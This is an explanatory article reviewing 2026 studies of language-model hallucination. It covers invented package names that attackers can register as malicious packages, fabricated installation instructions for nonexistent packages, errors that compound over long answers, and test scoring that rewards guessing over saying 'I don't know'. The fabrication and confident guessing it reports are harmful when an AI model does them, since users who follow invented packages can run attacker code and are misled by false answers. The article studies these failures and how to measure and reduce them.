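Programmers use packages, bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a harmful package under such a name, and its code then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the recommendation.

A study of 2024 models found that, on average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026, collected almost 200,000 answers and checked the package names against the live registries.

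| | Invented packages, share of mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

The worst models have improved a lot, but none of the five models beat the best model of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had similar results to the others. The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned but had the smallest share of answers with an invented package, partly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

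The comparison with 2024 is inexact. Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm, such as correct code in which a package goes by a different name. Removing them lowered the new models' rates by about a fifth. The 2024 figures probably include some of the same false alarms, so the best 2024 model's true rate may have been below 3.59%.

These results compare generations of models more than sizes, because most of the developers do not publish parameter counts. In the only comparison within a company, Anthropic's Haiku invented fewer packages than Sonnet by both measures, although Anthropic sells Haiku as the smaller and cheaper model.

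All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker could reach users of several chatbots by registering one package. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously belonged to harmful packages that the registries removed. However, only about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months.

### Impossible algorithms and plausible names

Churilov's models chose packages themselves, whereas Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied what happens when the user asks for something that does not exist. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in an endless stream of data using a fixed amount of memory. Others named an invented package or feature. They tested 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

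| Share of responses with fabricated content | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that are impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible packages and features that don't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fabricated content for all 22 requests about JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked about "dotenv-vault-lite", which does not exist, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Only MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better, and it still fabricated content for half of the requests.

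Model size and age are hard to separate in this table, because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since the versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters share a training recipe. The larger one fabricated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% versus 30%) but not on plausible names (80% versus 79%).

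The two kinds of request differ in the same way as systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can recognise an impossible algorithm by applying a general rule that textbooks repeat, but no rule shows that "dotenv-vault-lite" doesn't exist. Registries contain millions of packages, so a model that hasn't seen a name cannot easily tell whether it is invented or merely obscure. A larger model knows more real packages, but it would need to know nearly all of them before an unfamiliar name was good evidence that the package doesn't exist. A program can check whether the package exists by looking up its name in the registry.

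These rates are far higher than Churilov's because the user supplied the false name, which most programmers seldom do. Dasu and colleagues also counted a response as fabricated if the model warned that the package might not exist but still wrote code for it. Such responses made up 19% of the fabrications.

Models could probably decline more often without rejecting good requests, since only one of 1,547 responses to similar requests that a program could satisfy was a refusal. Models fabricated content in 64% of cases when the user wanted an example for internal documents, but in 44% when the user opened with "Quick question". Since wording can change how cautious the same model is, missing knowledge can't be the only cause of fabrication.

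### Errors that build up in long answers

A long answer gives a model many chances to be wrong, and later statements build on earlier ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) concludes that bigger language models are less reliable because errors multiply faster within their answers. A second model with web search checked each statement in answers from three model families. The figures below come from straight lines fitted to the error rates in biographies written by Qwen3 models. The error rate at the end is the starting rate plus the increase.

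| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Increase by the end | Error rate at the end | Increase relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 90.4% | 2.7 points | 93.1% | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.5% | 7.1 points | 89.6% | 9% |
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 24.3 points | 80.9% | 43% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% | 17.7 points | 58.3% | 44% |
| 14 billion | 21.7% | 15.2 points | 36.9% | 70% |
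| 32 billion | 20.3% | 22.3 points | 42.6% | 110% |

The conclusion rests on the last column, which divides the increase by the starting error rate. This ratio favours models that start with high error rates. A model that starts with 90.4% errors can get at most 9.6 points worse, which is 11% of its starting rate, while the 32-billion-parameter model's error rate could rise to nearly five times its starting value. In percentage points, the increase does not grow steadily with size, and is largest for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model also makes fewer errors at the end of its answers than the 4-billion-parameter model makes at the start.

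Chakrabarti's main results use a different statistical model, which also estimates how the odds of an error change during an answer. Odds, unlike error rates, are not capped at 100%. On a larger set of questions, the logarithm of the odds rose over an answer by 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 1.00 for the one with 4 billion parameters. For the three larger models, it rose by 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14. Errors become more common as answers go on, and the increase is greater in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one, but there is little sign of a further trend above that size.

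The order in which models present facts could explain some of the increase. A biography usually begins with what a person is famous for and goes on to less familiar details, which a model is less likely to know. Chakrabarti also found that errors are more likely after other errors. In answers that contained both true and false statements, the 8-billion-parameter model made an error 29% of the time after a supported statement and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The first error may not cause the second, though, because neighbouring statements tend to concern the same part of a person's life. A model that doesn't know where someone studied may get both the university and the year wrong.

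An experiment provides better evidence of cause. Chakrabarti had a larger model monitor a smaller one as it wrote, and adjusted the smaller model's word probabilities where the two disagreed sharply. This reduced errors in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. The method kept the average disagreement between the models constant, to avoid replacing one model's knowledge with the other's. But the larger model still influenced which words became less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge.

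The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but a long answer that starts well may become less accurate as it continues. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and all the models answered without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Tests that reward a guess

A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong may still guess if declining to answer earns no credit. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

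If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that guesses with a probability p of being right earns an average of p points. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions about the birthdays of people it has no information about will earn about 3 points and produce about 997 false answers. A model that declines every question will score 0 and rank lower.

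A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If each wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average:

p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). It should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when L is 1, 75% when L is 3, and 90% when L is 9. AA-Omniscience's main score uses a penalty of 1, so a model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would lose about 995 points.

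Kalai and colleagues (2026) showed how the choice of score could discourage developers from reducing hallucination. They asked four models 4,326 factual questions, then tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

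| | Right, ordinary | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

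Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Without the safeguard, announcing a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better to decline every question.

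These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those tests. Developers might also avoid training models to abstain because users dislike it, or because they have not found a reliable way to do it. Some prominent scores have begun to reward models for guessing less. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's overall index of model ability, and a low guessing rate another 5%. A model now scores higher on that index if it declines a question it would have got wrong, although another 10% of the index comes from a test that counts only right answers.

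### Names that look familiar

A model could decline to answer more accurately if it had an internal signal of whether it had information about the subject. Chakrabarti cites evidence of such signals from 2025 work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features, linked to particular people and things, that control whether a model declines or hallucinates.

Such a signal can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Li has long tested new models by asking about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. A model that had never encountered the contest would have had more reason to decline. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

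The package requests may involve a similar failure. Models detected 86% of misspelled package names but fabricated content for 94% of the requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript package. A name like "dotenv-vault-lite" combines parts that often appear in the real package names in training data, so models may treat it as familiar even though the full name is new.

This could also explain why models that have learned more facts do not always guess less. A small model whose training data never mention Henrika Solvander might answer "I don't know" when asked where she was born. A larger model that has learned that she had a workshop in Stockholm might recognise her name and guess that she was born there.
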